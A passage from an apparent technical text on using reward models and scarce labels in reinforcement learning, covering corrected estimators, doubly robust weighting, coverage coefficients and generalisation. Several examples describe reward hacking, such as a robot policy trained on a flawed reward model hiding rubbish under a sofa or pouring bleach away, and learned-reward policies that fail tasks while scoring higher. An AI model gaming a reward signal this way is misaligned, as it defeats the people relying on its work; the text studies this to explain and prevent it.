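Suppose the evaluator chose the 100 evenings at random and gave each a 1 if the office was clean and a 0 if it wasn't. The predictions average 0.70 over all 1,000 evenings. On the labelled evenings they average 0.71, while the labels average 0.60, so the predictions are 0.11 too high there on average. The labels-only estimate is 0.60, the plug-in estimate is 0.70, and the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59. The corrected estimate is slightly below the labels-only estimate because the labelled evenings had higher predictions on average than the whole log, which suggests that they were a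 little better than usual.

The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would vary between repeated samples. For the average of n independent numbers with variance v, it is √(v/n). Suppose that the true returns have a variance of 0.24 and the predictions a variance of 0.15, and that the remaining errors have a variance of 0.09 and are uncorrelated with the predictions. The standard errors are then:

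- labels only: √(0.24/100) = 0.049
- corrected: √(0.15/1000 + 0.09/100) = 0.032

The evaluator would have to inspect about 229 evenings to reach a standard error of 0.032 with labels alone. The plug-in estimate has the smallest standard error, √(0.15/1000) = 0.012, but this measures only variation around a wrong value. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the plug-in interval runs from 0.68 to 0.72 and the corrected one from 0.53 to 0.65.

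Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 labels. Even with unlimited unlabelled episodes, the standard error would fall to √(0.09/100) = 0.030, the same as 267 labels would give on their own. Reducing it further would require more labels or a better reward model.

With a bad enough model, the correction makes the estimate less precise. If the predictions had the same variance but were unrelated to the true returns, the standard error would be about 0.06, which is larger than with labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every prediction by a weight λ, where 0 gives the labels-only estimate and 1 gives the full correction. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ its variance is no larger than that of the labels-only estimate.

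Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the prediction model was fitted to other data. If the team fits the reward model to the same 100 labels, its errors on them will be smaller than on the other 900 evenings, and the correction will be too small. A model that has memorised the labels has no error on them, so the corrected estimate equals the plug-in estimate. The usual remedy is *cross-fitting*, which scores each labelled episode with a model fitted to other episodes, as Konyushkova and colleagues do in their self-training. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls it an open question whether valid intervals are possible without splitting the sample, and proves consistency and asymptotic normality for learned prediction rules.

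### When the chance of being labelled varies

So far, every evening had the same chance of an inspection. Statisticians call such labels *missing completely at random*. Labels are *missing at random* if an episode's chance of being labelled can vary but depends only on things recorded for every episode, labelled or not. When that chance varies, the simple correction can be wrong.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 evenings follow an office party. The evaluator inspects each of these with probability 1/4 and each of the 800 ordinary evenings with probability 1/16, which gives about 50 labels of each kind. The model's predictions are too high by 0.35 after parties and by 0.05 on ordinary evenings. The average error on the labelled evenings is 0.20, so the simple correction gives 0.50. But party evenings make up half of the labels and only a fifth of the log, so the average error over the whole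 log is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.11.

If the evaluator knows each episode's chance p of being labelled, the remedy is to divide each error by p:

(1/N) × [sum of f over all N episodes + sum of (Y − f)/p over the labelled episodes].

Each labelled party evening now counts for 4 evenings and each ordinary one for 16. The average error becomes (50 × 4 × 0.35 + 50 × 16 × 0.05)/1000 = 0.11, and the estimate is again 0.59. This formula is called augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW).

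The reweighted estimate is *doubly robust*, which means that it is right on average if either the chances are right or the model's errors average zero on each kind of evening. In the second case, the chances can be wrong because reweighting errors that average zero still gives an average of zero. If neither condition holds, the estimate can be biased.

The estimate is unstable when some episodes have only a small chance of being labelled. An episode with a 1 in 500 chance of a label counts as 500 episodes if it gets one. If some kind of episode has no chance of being labelled, this is a coverage problem that weighting cannot fix.

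The same idea applies when the labelled episodes come from an old policy and the unlabelled episodes come from a new one. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) tests this in a toy problem, using 5,000 historical episodes with known returns and only the beginnings of 100 episodes from the new policy. The weight is the probability of an episode's beginning under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The doubly robust estimate remained accurate when either this ratio or the prediction model was wrong.

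Labels can also be missing for reasons that depend on the reward itself. Suppose the only labels are complaints, which occupants send when the office is dirty. Every labelled evening then has a true return of 0, so every prediction above 0 looks too high, and the corrected estimate is too low even if the model is good. The log doesn't show the chance of a label, because that chance depends on a reward that nobody recorded.

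Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study this problem in settings such as health care, where records can be irregular or omit rewards beyond certain values. They show that the bias from missing rewards remains even after accounting for states and actions. To correct it, they use later states as indirect evidence of the missing rewards. For example, a patient's measurements the next day may reflect an outcome that wasn't recorded. The method requires that later states carry information about the reward without separately affecting whether it was recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) warns that assumptions about why data are missing are difficult to justify and often require knowledge of the subject. A project that chooses which episodes to label can avoid the problem by choosing them at random.

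### Treatment rules from health records

*Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues, 2020) uses this solution to study the treatment of inflammatory bowel disease. The data are the records of 1,272 patients taking infliximab or adalimumab, two drugs of the same class. Each patient is an episode with two actions, which are the choices of drug at the start and after six months. There is a reward of 1 if the patient is responding to treatment at six months and another 1 if the patient is responding at twelve months, so the return is 0, 1 or 2. Patients' responses were recorded in doctors' free-text notes, and reviewers had extracted them by hand for only 135 patients.

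The reward model used 15 features that software had extracted from the notes, such as mentions of bowel surgery. Some of this information only becomes available after the treatment, so the reward model can use it to estimate the outcome, but a rule for choosing the drug can't.

The team learned the treatment rule with a form of *Q-learning*, which works backwards from the last decision. It first fits a regression that predicts the twelve-month outcome from the patient's history and second treatment. It then adds the predicted outcome of the best second treatment to the six-month outcome, and fits another regression to predict this total from the first treatment and the information available at the start. The rule chooses the drug with the higher prediction at each decision. To include patients without annotated outcomes, Sonabend-W and colleagues added three steps:

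1. **Impute.** Fit a flexible model, such as a random forest, to the annotated outcomes.
2. **Refit.** Adjust its predictions so that the errors on held-out annotated patients average zero, both overall and when multiplied by each variable in the final regression.
3. **Project.** Run the regressions on the unannotated patients, with the adjusted predictions as outcomes.

The second step can correct patterns of error that the single correction in the office example would miss, and the treatment rule depends on such patterns. For example, if the random forest overrates adalimumab more for older patients, subtracting one number from every prediction leaves that pattern in place, while the refit removes the linear part of it.

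The six-month outcome caused a further difficulty because it is both a reward and an input to the second regression. That regression needs the average of the squared outcome, which differs from the square of the predicted outcome. If the outcome is coded 0 or 1 and a patient has a 50 per cent chance of responding, the squared prediction is 0.25, but the squared outcome averages 0.5. The team therefore fitted separate models for the squares and products.

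Estimating the value of the resulting rule is harder than in the office example, because the doctors often chose a different drug from the one that the rule recommends. For a single decision, the estimate for each patient is

Q(s, d) + w × (Y − Q(s, d)),

where Q(s, d) is the predicted outcome of the recommended drug d for a patient in state s. The weight w is zero if the patient took the other drug. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the probability that doctors prescribe d to such a patient. If they prescribe it to a quarter of similar patients, w is 4. This has the same form as the AIPW formula, with the chance of a treatment in place of the chance of a label. The full method handles two decisions and imputes the terms that involve missing outcomes. It gives the right answer in large samples if either the Q-functions or the treatment probabilities are right. It also assumes that the records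 include everything that affected both the choice of drug and the outcome.

The method multiplies the weights from successive decisions, so ten choices that each had a probability of one half give a weight of 1,024. Sonabend-W and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes much more variable over longer periods, so the method suits a few medical decisions better than a robot episode with hundreds of steps.

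In simulations with the same numbers of patients, the labels-only standard errors for the treatment effects were about 1.6 times as large as those of the semi-supervised method with a random forest. The standard errors of the value estimates improved less. In the simpler simulation, they fell from 0.27 to 0.21 when all models were right, from 0.24 to 0.19 when the Q-functions were wrong, and from 0.28 to 0.22 when the treatment probabilities were wrong. The bias never exceeded 0.04, against a true value of just over 6.

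On the real records, the labels-only method estimated a value of 0.851 with a standard error of 0.486, and the semi-supervised method estimated 0.871 with a standard error of 0.397. Labels alone would need about 200 annotated patients, instead of 135, to reach the smaller standard error. But a 95 per cent interval around the second estimate runs from about 0.1 to 1.6, which is most of the possible range. The two methods produced different treatment rules, and the estimates are far too imprecise to show which rule is better.

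The standard errors for the regression coefficients on the real records fell by more, usually to less than half. For example, the semi-supervised method showed that adalimumab worked less well in older patients, which the labels-only method couldn't detect. Some of these standard errors are probably too small. One fell by a factor of 3.2, about as much as expected if reviewers had annotated every patient. In a simulation that imitated the records, some of the 95 per cent intervals contained the true coefficient only 88 to 90 per cent of the time.

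### Why good evaluation does not ensure good training

A reward model can give an accurate estimate of a policy's average return and still be a poor training signal. Suppose the robot puts rubbish in the bin on half the evenings and hides it under a sofa on the other half. The true returns are 0.8 and 0.4, but the model predicts 0.5 and 0.7. Both sets average 0.6, so the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the correction is zero. A policy trained on these predictions would learn to hide the rubbish every evening, and its true return would fall to 0.4.

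If the model instead overrates every evening by 0.11, the plug-in estimate is wrong, but every comparison between evenings is right, and training on the scores leads to the same policy as training on the true returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that learning a policy only requires the right sign for the difference between actions, so an error that leaves their order unchanged doesn't affect which policy is learned. Estimating the value of the chosen policy is more demanding, and the survey uses an independent evaluation sample for it, because the policy that looks best may owe part of its estimate to luck in the data used to choose it.

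A constant error on every step also cancels if all episodes have the same length. With an error of c per step and T steps, every policy's predicted return changes by cT. In episodes of variable length, the change depends on how long the agent continues. Suppose a robot can finish its work in 10 steps and earn a reward of 1, or wander around for 100 steps and earn nothing. If the model adds 0.02 to every step, finishing scores 1.2 and wandering scores 2.0. If the model subtracts 0.02 from every step, completing a 60-step task for the same reward scores −0.2, while giving up after one step, if the robot can end the episode, scores −0.02. *SocialRL* (2026), on training language models in multi-turn conversations, derives that with discounting, subtracting a constant from each reward changes the return by that constant times the discounted number of remaining steps.

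Some training methods remove constant errors automatically. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number therefore has no effect. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) considers rewards of 0 or 1 that are wrong at known rates. If 10 per cent of wrong answers get a 1 and 20 per cent of right answers get a 0, the expected gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The usual correction for such noise restores the gap to 1, but GRPO's standardisation cancels that correction, so the paper's method also has to correct the scale of the update. These errors weaken the training signal without reversing it, because their rates don't depend on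 what else is in the answer. If the reward model accepted long wrong answers more often than short ones, the policy could gain reward by writing longer answers.

A reward model can be a better training signal than the true reward for a while. In the language-model experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), policies trained on a reward model sometimes gained more true reward in the first few passes through the data than policies trained on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward of the policies trained on the reward model levelled off sooner and could fall. The average error measured on the labelled episodes also applies only to the policy that produced them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, the model has to be reliable where optimisation will lead the policy as well as on the existing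 labels.

### Correcting the gradient

To help training, a correction has to change which behaviour scores highest. One approach is to correct the *gradient*, the list of numbers that determines how each parameter changes in a training step. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, consider a small set of examples with human labels and a large set that a language model has labelled. They start from an earlier method, PP-SSL (2025), which computes three gradients:

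- H, from the human labels on the small set
- M, from the model's labels on the same small set
- U, from the model's labels on the large set

The method then updates the parameters with H + λ(U − M), which is the corrected estimator with gradients in place of returns. U and M have the same expected value, so their difference doesn't bias the update.

A gradient has one component per parameter, so the correction can differ from one parameter to another. For example, language models that act as judges often favour long answers. In a simple reward model with one parameter for an answer's length and one for its correctness, the human labels could lower the first and leave the second unchanged.

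The corrected gradient has the same limitation as the corrected average. Frankel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, the small human-labelled set keeps the gradient's variance above a certain level, however many model labels are added. They therefore give the human labels less weight when the model's labels are good enough, accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance.

The office example shows the trade-off. Let B be the reward model's true average error, and suppose that there are unlimited unlabelled episodes. Applying only a fraction a of the correction gives an expected squared error of

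(1 − a)²B² + a² × 0.0009,

where 0.0009 is the variance of the measured error, 0.09/100. The best fraction is B²/(B² + 0.0009). If B is 0.11, this is 0.93, and there is little to gain from a partial correction. If B is 0.02, the best fraction is 0.31, and the typical error falls from 0.030 to 0.017.

In practice B is unknown, and estimating it from 100 labels gives a standard error of 0.03, which is too large to distinguish 0.02 from zero. Frankel and colleagues have the same difficulty with gradients. Their algorithm splits each labelled batch in half, so that the noise in the two halves is independent, and uses products of estimates from the two halves to adjust the weights throughout training. The update remains biased as long as the human labels have less than full weight.

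Frankel and colleagues apply the method to reward models, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In GRPO, the trusted source and the model both score the same answers to the labelled prompts, while only the model scores answers to the unlabelled prompts. The algorithm standardises the two sets of rewards separately before combining the gradients, because averaging the rewards first would give a different update. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier semi-supervised methods when human labels are scarce. Their largest experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so they provide little evidence about the largest systems.

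*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) instead protects preference training against errors in either of two models. One predicts which answer people prefer, and the other is the reference policy, which gives the probability of each answer. They correspond to the predicted outcomes and treatment probabilities in the study of bowel disease. Answer probabilities are often easier to get right than treatment probabilities, because a developer who generated the answers can compute their probabilities exactly.

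## Coverage: where the labelled data must lie

A reward model learns from labelled steps, but its errors only do harm on the steps that a policy takes or could have taken. Four collections of steps therefore matter:

- the labelled steps, which supply all the information about the reward
- the unlabelled steps, which add information about what each action leads to
- the steps that the best possible policy would take
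- the steps that the trained policy takes

*Coverage* is how well a dataset represents the steps a given policy takes. The labels need to cover the best policy, because otherwise training has no reliable evidence that its behaviour is good. They may also need to cover the trained policy, which tends to move towards steps that the reward model overrates. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so the labels can only be sure to cover it if they cover every policy it could produce. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) distinguishes this all-policy coverage from the much weaker requirement of covering only the best policy. The weaker requirement can be enough if the training method lowers predicted rewards where the reward model is uncertain.

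### A coefficient for coverage

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of d numbers, its feature vector φ(s, a). The coverage coefficient of a dataset with N steps is the largest number C for which

(1/N) × [sum of φφᵀ over the dataset] ⪰ C × [average of φφᵀ under the best policy],

whatever state the best policy starts from. The symbol ⪰ means that the inequality holds in every direction of the feature space. In words, take any combination of features and compare its average squared size in the dataset with its average squared size under the best policy. C is the smallest of these ratios.

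If every kind of step has its own feature, C is the smallest ratio of a step's frequency in the data to its frequency under the best policy. Suppose the best cleaning policy spends 80 per cent of its steps vacuuming and 20 per cent emptying bins. A log contains 60 per cent vacuuming, 10 per cent emptying bins and 30 per cent hiding rubbish under the sofa. The ratios are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for vacuuming and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for emptying bins, so C is 0.5. Hiding rubbish doesn't affect C because the best policy never does it. C is 1 if the dataset was recorded from the best policy, and 0 if it lacks any kind of step that policy takes.

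Many theorems instead compare frequencies for every state and action. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls this a standard assumption, and notes that a weaker version tests the ratio of these frequencies only against functions the model could learn. Hu and colleagues' coefficient is of this weaker kind, and it treats two steps with the same features as the same step, even if their camera images differ.

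### How uncertain a linear reward model is

Suppose that the true reward is linear in the features, so that r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ for some unknown list of weights θ. Least squares on the labelled steps, with a small penalty on large weights, gives an estimate θ̂. The labels also determine the matrix

Λ = I + [sum of φφᵀ over the labelled steps],

where I is the identity matrix. With high probability, the true weights satisfy (θ − θ̂)ᵀΛ(θ − θ̂) ≤ α², where α grows very slowly with the number of labels. This inequality describes an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in directions with many labels and wide in directions with few. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the predicted reward for a step is then at most α × σ(s, a), with

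σ(s, a) = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

Suppose φ is (1, 0) for vacuuming and (0, 1) for emptying a bin. With 99 labelled steps of vacuuming and none of emptying bins, Λ is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two weights, the ellipsoid is 100e₁² + e₂² ≤ α². Therefore |e₁| is at most α/10 and |e₂| is at most α, so σ is 0.1 for vacuuming and 1 for emptying bins.

Three labelled steps of emptying bins would raise the second diagonal entry of Λ to 4 and cut that σ to 0.5. A million unlabelled steps would change neither, because Λ sums over labelled steps only. A step that mixes the two features is nearly as uncertain as its less familiar part. For example, with the original 99 labels, a step with φ = (0.6, 0.8) has σ = √(0.36/100 + 0.64) ≈ 0.80.

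The guaranteed limits on the model's error are much larger than σ. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, Hu and colleagues' formula gives an α of about 4.7 in this example. The error is therefore at most 0.47 for vacuuming and 4.7 for emptying bins, but the second limit is uninformative because the reward cannot exceed 1. In practice, σ is more useful for comparing steps than for stating how wrong a prediction could be.

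### What each kind of data contributes

Let the labelled data have N₀ steps and coverage C₀, and the unlabelled data N₁ steps and coverage C₁. Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of the trained policy is at most

(2cM/(1 − γ)²) × √(d³ζ₁/(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁)) + (4M/(1 − γ)) × √(d²ζ₂/(N₀C₀)).

M is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor, c is an unspecified constant, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies to training on predictions lowered by ασ, and there is none for training on the raw predictions.

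The term before the plus sign is the *offline error*, which comes from limited knowledge of where actions lead. It would remain even if every step had a true reward. Labelled and unlabelled steps reduce it equally, because both record what happened after each action. The other term is the *reward bias*, which depends only on the labelled data. In both terms the number of steps is multiplied by their coverage, so 10,000 labelled steps with a coverage of 0.01 have the same effect as 100 with a coverage of 1.

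Suppose that 50 evenings have labels and 4,950 do not. If both sets have the same coverage, adding the unlabelled evenings cuts the offline error to √(50/5000), or a tenth, of its value with the labelled evenings alone. If the unlabelled evenings have only a tenth of the coverage, the offline error falls to about 30 per cent of its labelled-only value. The reward bias is the same in all of these cases. With unlimited unlabelled data of positive coverage, the offline error disappears and the problem becomes a *linear bandit*, which means choosing among options with known features and an unknown linear payoff.

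Unlabelled data can still improve the total bound a great deal, because the offline error is usually the larger term. It contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, and an extra factor of √d, while the reward bias contains only 1/(1 − γ), which is 100. Unlabelled data should therefore help most in long tasks with many features. This conclusion comes from comparing two upper bounds, and the policies themselves might compare differently. However, Hu and colleagues construct a worst-case dataset on which the regret matches the bound, so no analysis could prove a tighter bound that holds for every dataset.

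### What depends on linearity

The theorem assumes that the designer knows the features in advance and that both the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in them. A task with a short list of states and actions always satisfies this, since each state-action combination can have its own feature. But d then equals the number of combinations, and a label on one gives no information about any other. A robot that works from camera images must use far fewer features than there are possible images, so linearity becomes a restrictive assumption.

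When the restriction fails, σ can be small where the model is badly wrong. Suppose one feature indicates that the robot is vacuuming and another that a meeting is in progress. There are 99 labelled steps of vacuuming in an empty room and 99 of waiting quietly during a meeting, all with good rewards. For a step of vacuuming during a meeting, scaled to length 1, φ is (0.71, 0.71) and σ is 0.1. The linear model predicts a good reward with low uncertainty, although nobody has labelled an example of this combination. If the designer had included a third feature for the combination, σ would be 0.58, but the designer can't tell from the labels that this feature is missing.

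A neural network learns its features from the data, so there is no fixed φ from which to compute Λ, and the theorem does not apply. Its designers have to estimate the uncertainty another way, such as from the disagreement between several networks.

### Three ways to spend a thousand labels

The earlier log of vacuuming, bins and hidden rubbish shows how much it matters which steps are labelled. Suppose the log has 10,000 steps and the evaluator labels 1,000 of them. Each kind of step has its own feature. The table gives the number of labelled steps of each kind, with σ in brackets.

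| Labelled steps | Vacuuming | Emptying bins | Hiding rubbish | C₀ | N₀C₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 6,000 (0.01) | 1,000 (0.03) | 3,000 (0.02) | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Random tenth | 600 (0.04) | 100 (0.10) | 300 (0.06) | 0.5 | 500 |
| Demonstrations only | 800 (0.04) | 200 (0.07) | 0 (1.00) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Failures only | 600 (0.04) | 0 (1.00) | 400 (0.05) | 0 | 0 |

A random tenth of the steps in a log has about the same coverage as the whole log. The reward bias is √10, or 3.2, times what it would be with every step labelled, and the offline error doesn't change. However, random labels can miss rare steps. If the log contained only 20 steps of emptying bins, there would be a 12 per cent chance that a random tenth included none of them. If all 20 were on the same evening and the evaluator labelled whole evenings chosen at random, the chance would be 90 per cent.

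Demonstrations give the smallest reward bias of the three, 2.2 times that of full labelling, provided the demonstrator behaves like the best policy. They give the model no information about hiding rubbish, but this doesn't affect the bound, because the best policy never hides rubbish and the lowered predictions keep the trained policy away from it. If the predictions aren't lowered, a network trained only on well-cleaned rooms could score hidden rubbish as highly as rubbish in a bin. Konyushkova and colleagues reduced this risk by also fitting the model to unlabelled episodes.

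Labelled failures have a coverage of 0 because they never show the robot emptying a bin, so the bound is infinite. Another thousand failures of the same kind would leave it infinite. The lowered prediction for emptying a bin is zero, so the policy isn't rewarded for doing it. Labelling 100 steps of emptying bins would raise N₀C₀ from 0 to about 500, the same as for the random tenth.

These comparisons are more informative than the absolute size of the bound. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and the labels of the random tenth, the reward bias term alone is about 184 (taking δ, the theorem's confidence parameter, as 0.05), while no policy can have a regret above 100 in this task.

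### Whether episode labels need wider coverage

Everything so far assumed a label for each step. If each episode is labelled only with its total reward, the data can cover every step the best policy takes and still not determine the reward for each one, as in the earlier example of the door and the light switch.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) estimates step rewards from such totals by least squares. It represents an episode by how often each state-action pair occurs, because the expected total is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the pair's unknown reward. The formula for σ still works if the counts replace the features. Suppose 99 labelled episodes each contain one door opening and one press of the switch, so their counts are (1, 1). Another episode with both events has a σ of 0.10, but an episode with only the switch press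 has a σ of 0.71. One labelled episode with only the switch press lowers this to 0.58, and ten lower it to 0.29. The earlier example needed only one such episode because it assumed exact labels, while this formula allows for noise.

In Efroni and colleagues' setting, the agent collects its own episodes and can deliberately vary the counts. Their best regret bound for known transitions is proportional to SAT√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, with S states, A actions, T steps per episode and K episodes. The bound on average regret per episode therefore halves each time K quadruples. The algorithm that achieves this bound is too slow to run on large problems, and a practical alternative has a bound larger by a factor of √(SA).

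*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm that learns from only one verdict of good or bad per episode. Its average regret goes to zero, assuming the verdicts follow a parametric model. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, however, that episode labels can be exponentially less efficient than step labels when the agent has to learn general functions instead of a table of values.

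#### Covering steps and covering whole episodes

An offline method has to work with the combinations of state and action in its log. Theorists of offline learning often measure coverage by the *concentrability coefficient*, which divides how often a state-action pair or episode occurs under the policy by how often it occurs in the log, so a larger value means worse coverage. The step ratio is the largest value for any state and action at any point in the episode, and the episode ratio is the largest for any complete episode.

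The episode ratio can be much larger than the step ratio. Suppose a task has 20 choices that don't affect each other, the best policy always chooses correctly, and the logged policy chooses correctly half the time. The step ratio is 2, but the episode ratio is 2²⁰, about a million. A log of 1,000 episodes would contain each correct choice about 500 times, but probably no episode in which all 20 were correct.

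Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that covering single steps is not always enough when the labels are preferences between episodes. Their counterexample translates to the office as follows. At the end of each evening, the robot puts a bottle and then a sheet of paper into either the left or the right bin. In the log, it always put exactly one of them into the left bin. There are two hypotheses about the reward:

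- Each item in the left bin earns 1, and each item in the right bin earns 0.
- Each item in the right bin earns 1, and each item in the left bin earns 0.

Every logged evening has a total of 1 under both hypotheses, so no number of totals or comparisons can distinguish the hypotheses. If the log divides evenly between the two patterns, the step ratio is only 2. Under each hypothesis, the best policy earns 2, but any single policy's expected totals under the two hypotheses add up to 2, so it falls at least 1 short under one of them. A reliable label for a single item would have shown which hypothesis was true.

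Zhan and colleagues also give a method that works when coverage is good enough. It finds the reward functions that fit the preferences almost as well as the best-fitting one, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. Its regret depends on a coefficient that is at most the square root of the episode ratio if the method compares policies with one of the distributions that produced the data. The coefficient can be much smaller if the possible reward functions are restricted, for example to linear ones. When the transitions are unknown, the regret bound has a second term, much like Hu and colleagues' offline error, which requires coverage only of single steps.

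#### When covering steps is enough

Jia and colleagues reach a more favourable result by assuming that one *Markov* policy produced the log, which means that it chose each action from the current state alone. They fit step rewards to n episode totals by least squares, as in the loss for totals described earlier. For any policy, the difference between its predicted and true average return is then at most a constant times

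T^(3/2) × √(C log(|𝓡|/δ)/n),

where C is that policy's step ratio, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The true reward function has to be among the candidates, and the scale is such that every total lies between 0 and 1. The episode ratio doesn't appear.

A Markov policy could not have produced the log of bottles and paper if the robot's state didn't include where the bottle went, because it would have to choose a bin for the paper without that information. If it chose each bin half the time, both items would go to the left on a quarter of evenings, and the total of 2 or 0 would identify the correct hypothesis.

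The general proof follows the same idea. The model's errors on single steps may cancel within an episode, so an accurate total doesn't guarantee accurate steps. But under a Markov policy, what happens after a state is independent of what happened before it. If the accumulated error before a frequently visited state varied between episodes, later errors could not consistently cancel it, and the error of the total would vary too. So if the totals are accurate, the accumulated error at each such state must be nearly constant across episodes. The errors then also cancel under another policy that passes through the same states. The step ratio limits how often that policy can reach states where this fails.

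The result leads to a version of "fit, score, train" that fits the reward model to half of the labelled episodes and uses it to score the other half. It ignores the totals in the second half, so unlabelled episodes from the same policy would work equally well. Because the reward model is fixed before the policy is trained, the guarantee needs data that covers all policies. Jia and colleagues show that some pessimistic algorithms need data that covers only the best policy.

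Jia and colleagues extend their theorem to preferences, so *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes too far in concluding from Zhan and colleagues' lower bound that covering whole episodes is essential for learning from preferences offline. But the theorem's assumption is easy to violate in practice. The counterexample is a log that combines two Markov policies, one that puts the bottle left and the paper right and another that does the reverse. Robot logs often combine several sources, as Cabi and colleagues' did.

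Even where the theorem applies, its factor of T^(3/2) makes the number of labels in the bound grow as T³, which is 64 million for an episode of 400 steps. Jia and colleagues leave open whether such factors are necessary. The arm experiments suggest that far fewer labels are needed in practice, since step labels reduced the number of labelled episodes only 6 to 12 times. Preferences add a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible returns. When one episode is much better than another, people almost always prefer it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

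#### Language models

For language models, the two ratios are nearly the same. If each action adds a word or part of a word, the state is the entire text so far, and the last state contains almost the whole answer. Covering the best policy's last step then means covering its complete answers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their bound offers little improvement in this case. It helps more in tasks such as robotics, where many different histories can lead to the same state.

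Developers of language models can also label a solution step from outcomes, by letting the model finish the solution from that step several times and averaging the results. This average estimates the *Q-value*, the expected return after taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. Jia and colleagues prove that training on Q-values as rewards can lead to the wrong policy, because it counts the same future reward at every step.

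Suppose a robot earns 1 if it empties a bin immediately and 0.5 if it waits until the last of ten steps. The policy used for the labels always waits until the last step. Waiting therefore has a Q-value of 0.5 at each of the ten steps, which adds up to 5. Emptying the bin immediately has a Q-value of 1 and leaves nothing to earn afterwards. A policy trained to maximise the sum of Q-values would wait, and so earn 0.5 instead of 1.

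The remedy is to subtract the state's value from each Q-value, which gives the *advantage* of the action over what the policy would have done. Waiting then scores 0 at every step, and emptying the bin immediately scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The advantages along an episode add up, on average, to the difference in return between the new policy and the old one, so maximising them gives the same best policy as the true reward. These labels also need coverage, because the guarantee weakens as the partial solutions that developers labelled become less like the ones the trained policy will reach.

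## Generalisation: when a predictor is right beyond its labels

Whether a reward model scores an unlabelled step correctly depends on the dataset's coverage and also on the model's *generalisation*, which is how it extends its labels to new steps. Suppose an evaluator has labelled 50 evenings in an office with a pale carpet. One model has learned to detect dirt and another to detect dark patches. They agree on all 50 evenings because every dark patch was dirt. In an office with a dark carpet, the dirt detector still works, but the other model gives every evening a low score. Both models learned from the same labels, so coverage can't explain the difference.

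### What the labels have to share with the rest

A prediction for an unlabelled step is only as good as three assumptions behind it.

One condition for generalising is that the same reward function governs the labelled and unlabelled data. This fails if evaluators change their standards, or if the reward depends on something missing from the model's input. For example, paper on the floor may be rubbish in an accountant's office but a drawing in an architect's. A single function can give the right reward in both offices if the state records whose office it is. Otherwise, the same state has two true rewards, and the model will predict something in between.

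The model must also be able to express the true reward. In the earlier example, a model that gives separate rewards for the door and the light switch can't do this if the switch only matters once the door is open. A more flexible model can, but if it can represent every possible function, some of those functions fit all the labels and are wrong on every unlabelled step. The labels are informative about other steps only because the model or the fitting procedure favours some functions over others.

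Finally, the model's features have to separate what earns the reward from what accompanies it. The 2016 survey that proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning gives the example of a cleaning robot that normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach consumption predicts a good verdict. But a policy trained on that prediction could pour the bleach down the drain. The labels contradict the prediction only if some of the labelled episodes include wasted bleach.

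### Accurate comparisons and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this last assumption on three simulated tasks. A robot had to move the tip of its arm to a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The team trained an expert policy on the true reward and added different amounts of noise to the policy to produce episodes of varying quality. They used the true reward to label which of two episodes was better. Each reward model was trained on 52,326 of these comparisons, and its inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward.

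The table compares policies trained on the learned rewards with policies trained on the true rewards. Results are averaged over three runs. The last two columns show the reward model's predicted return for each policy.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Predicted return, policy from learned reward | Predicted return, policy from true reward |
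|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Every reward model scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so poor training of the policies can't explain these failures.

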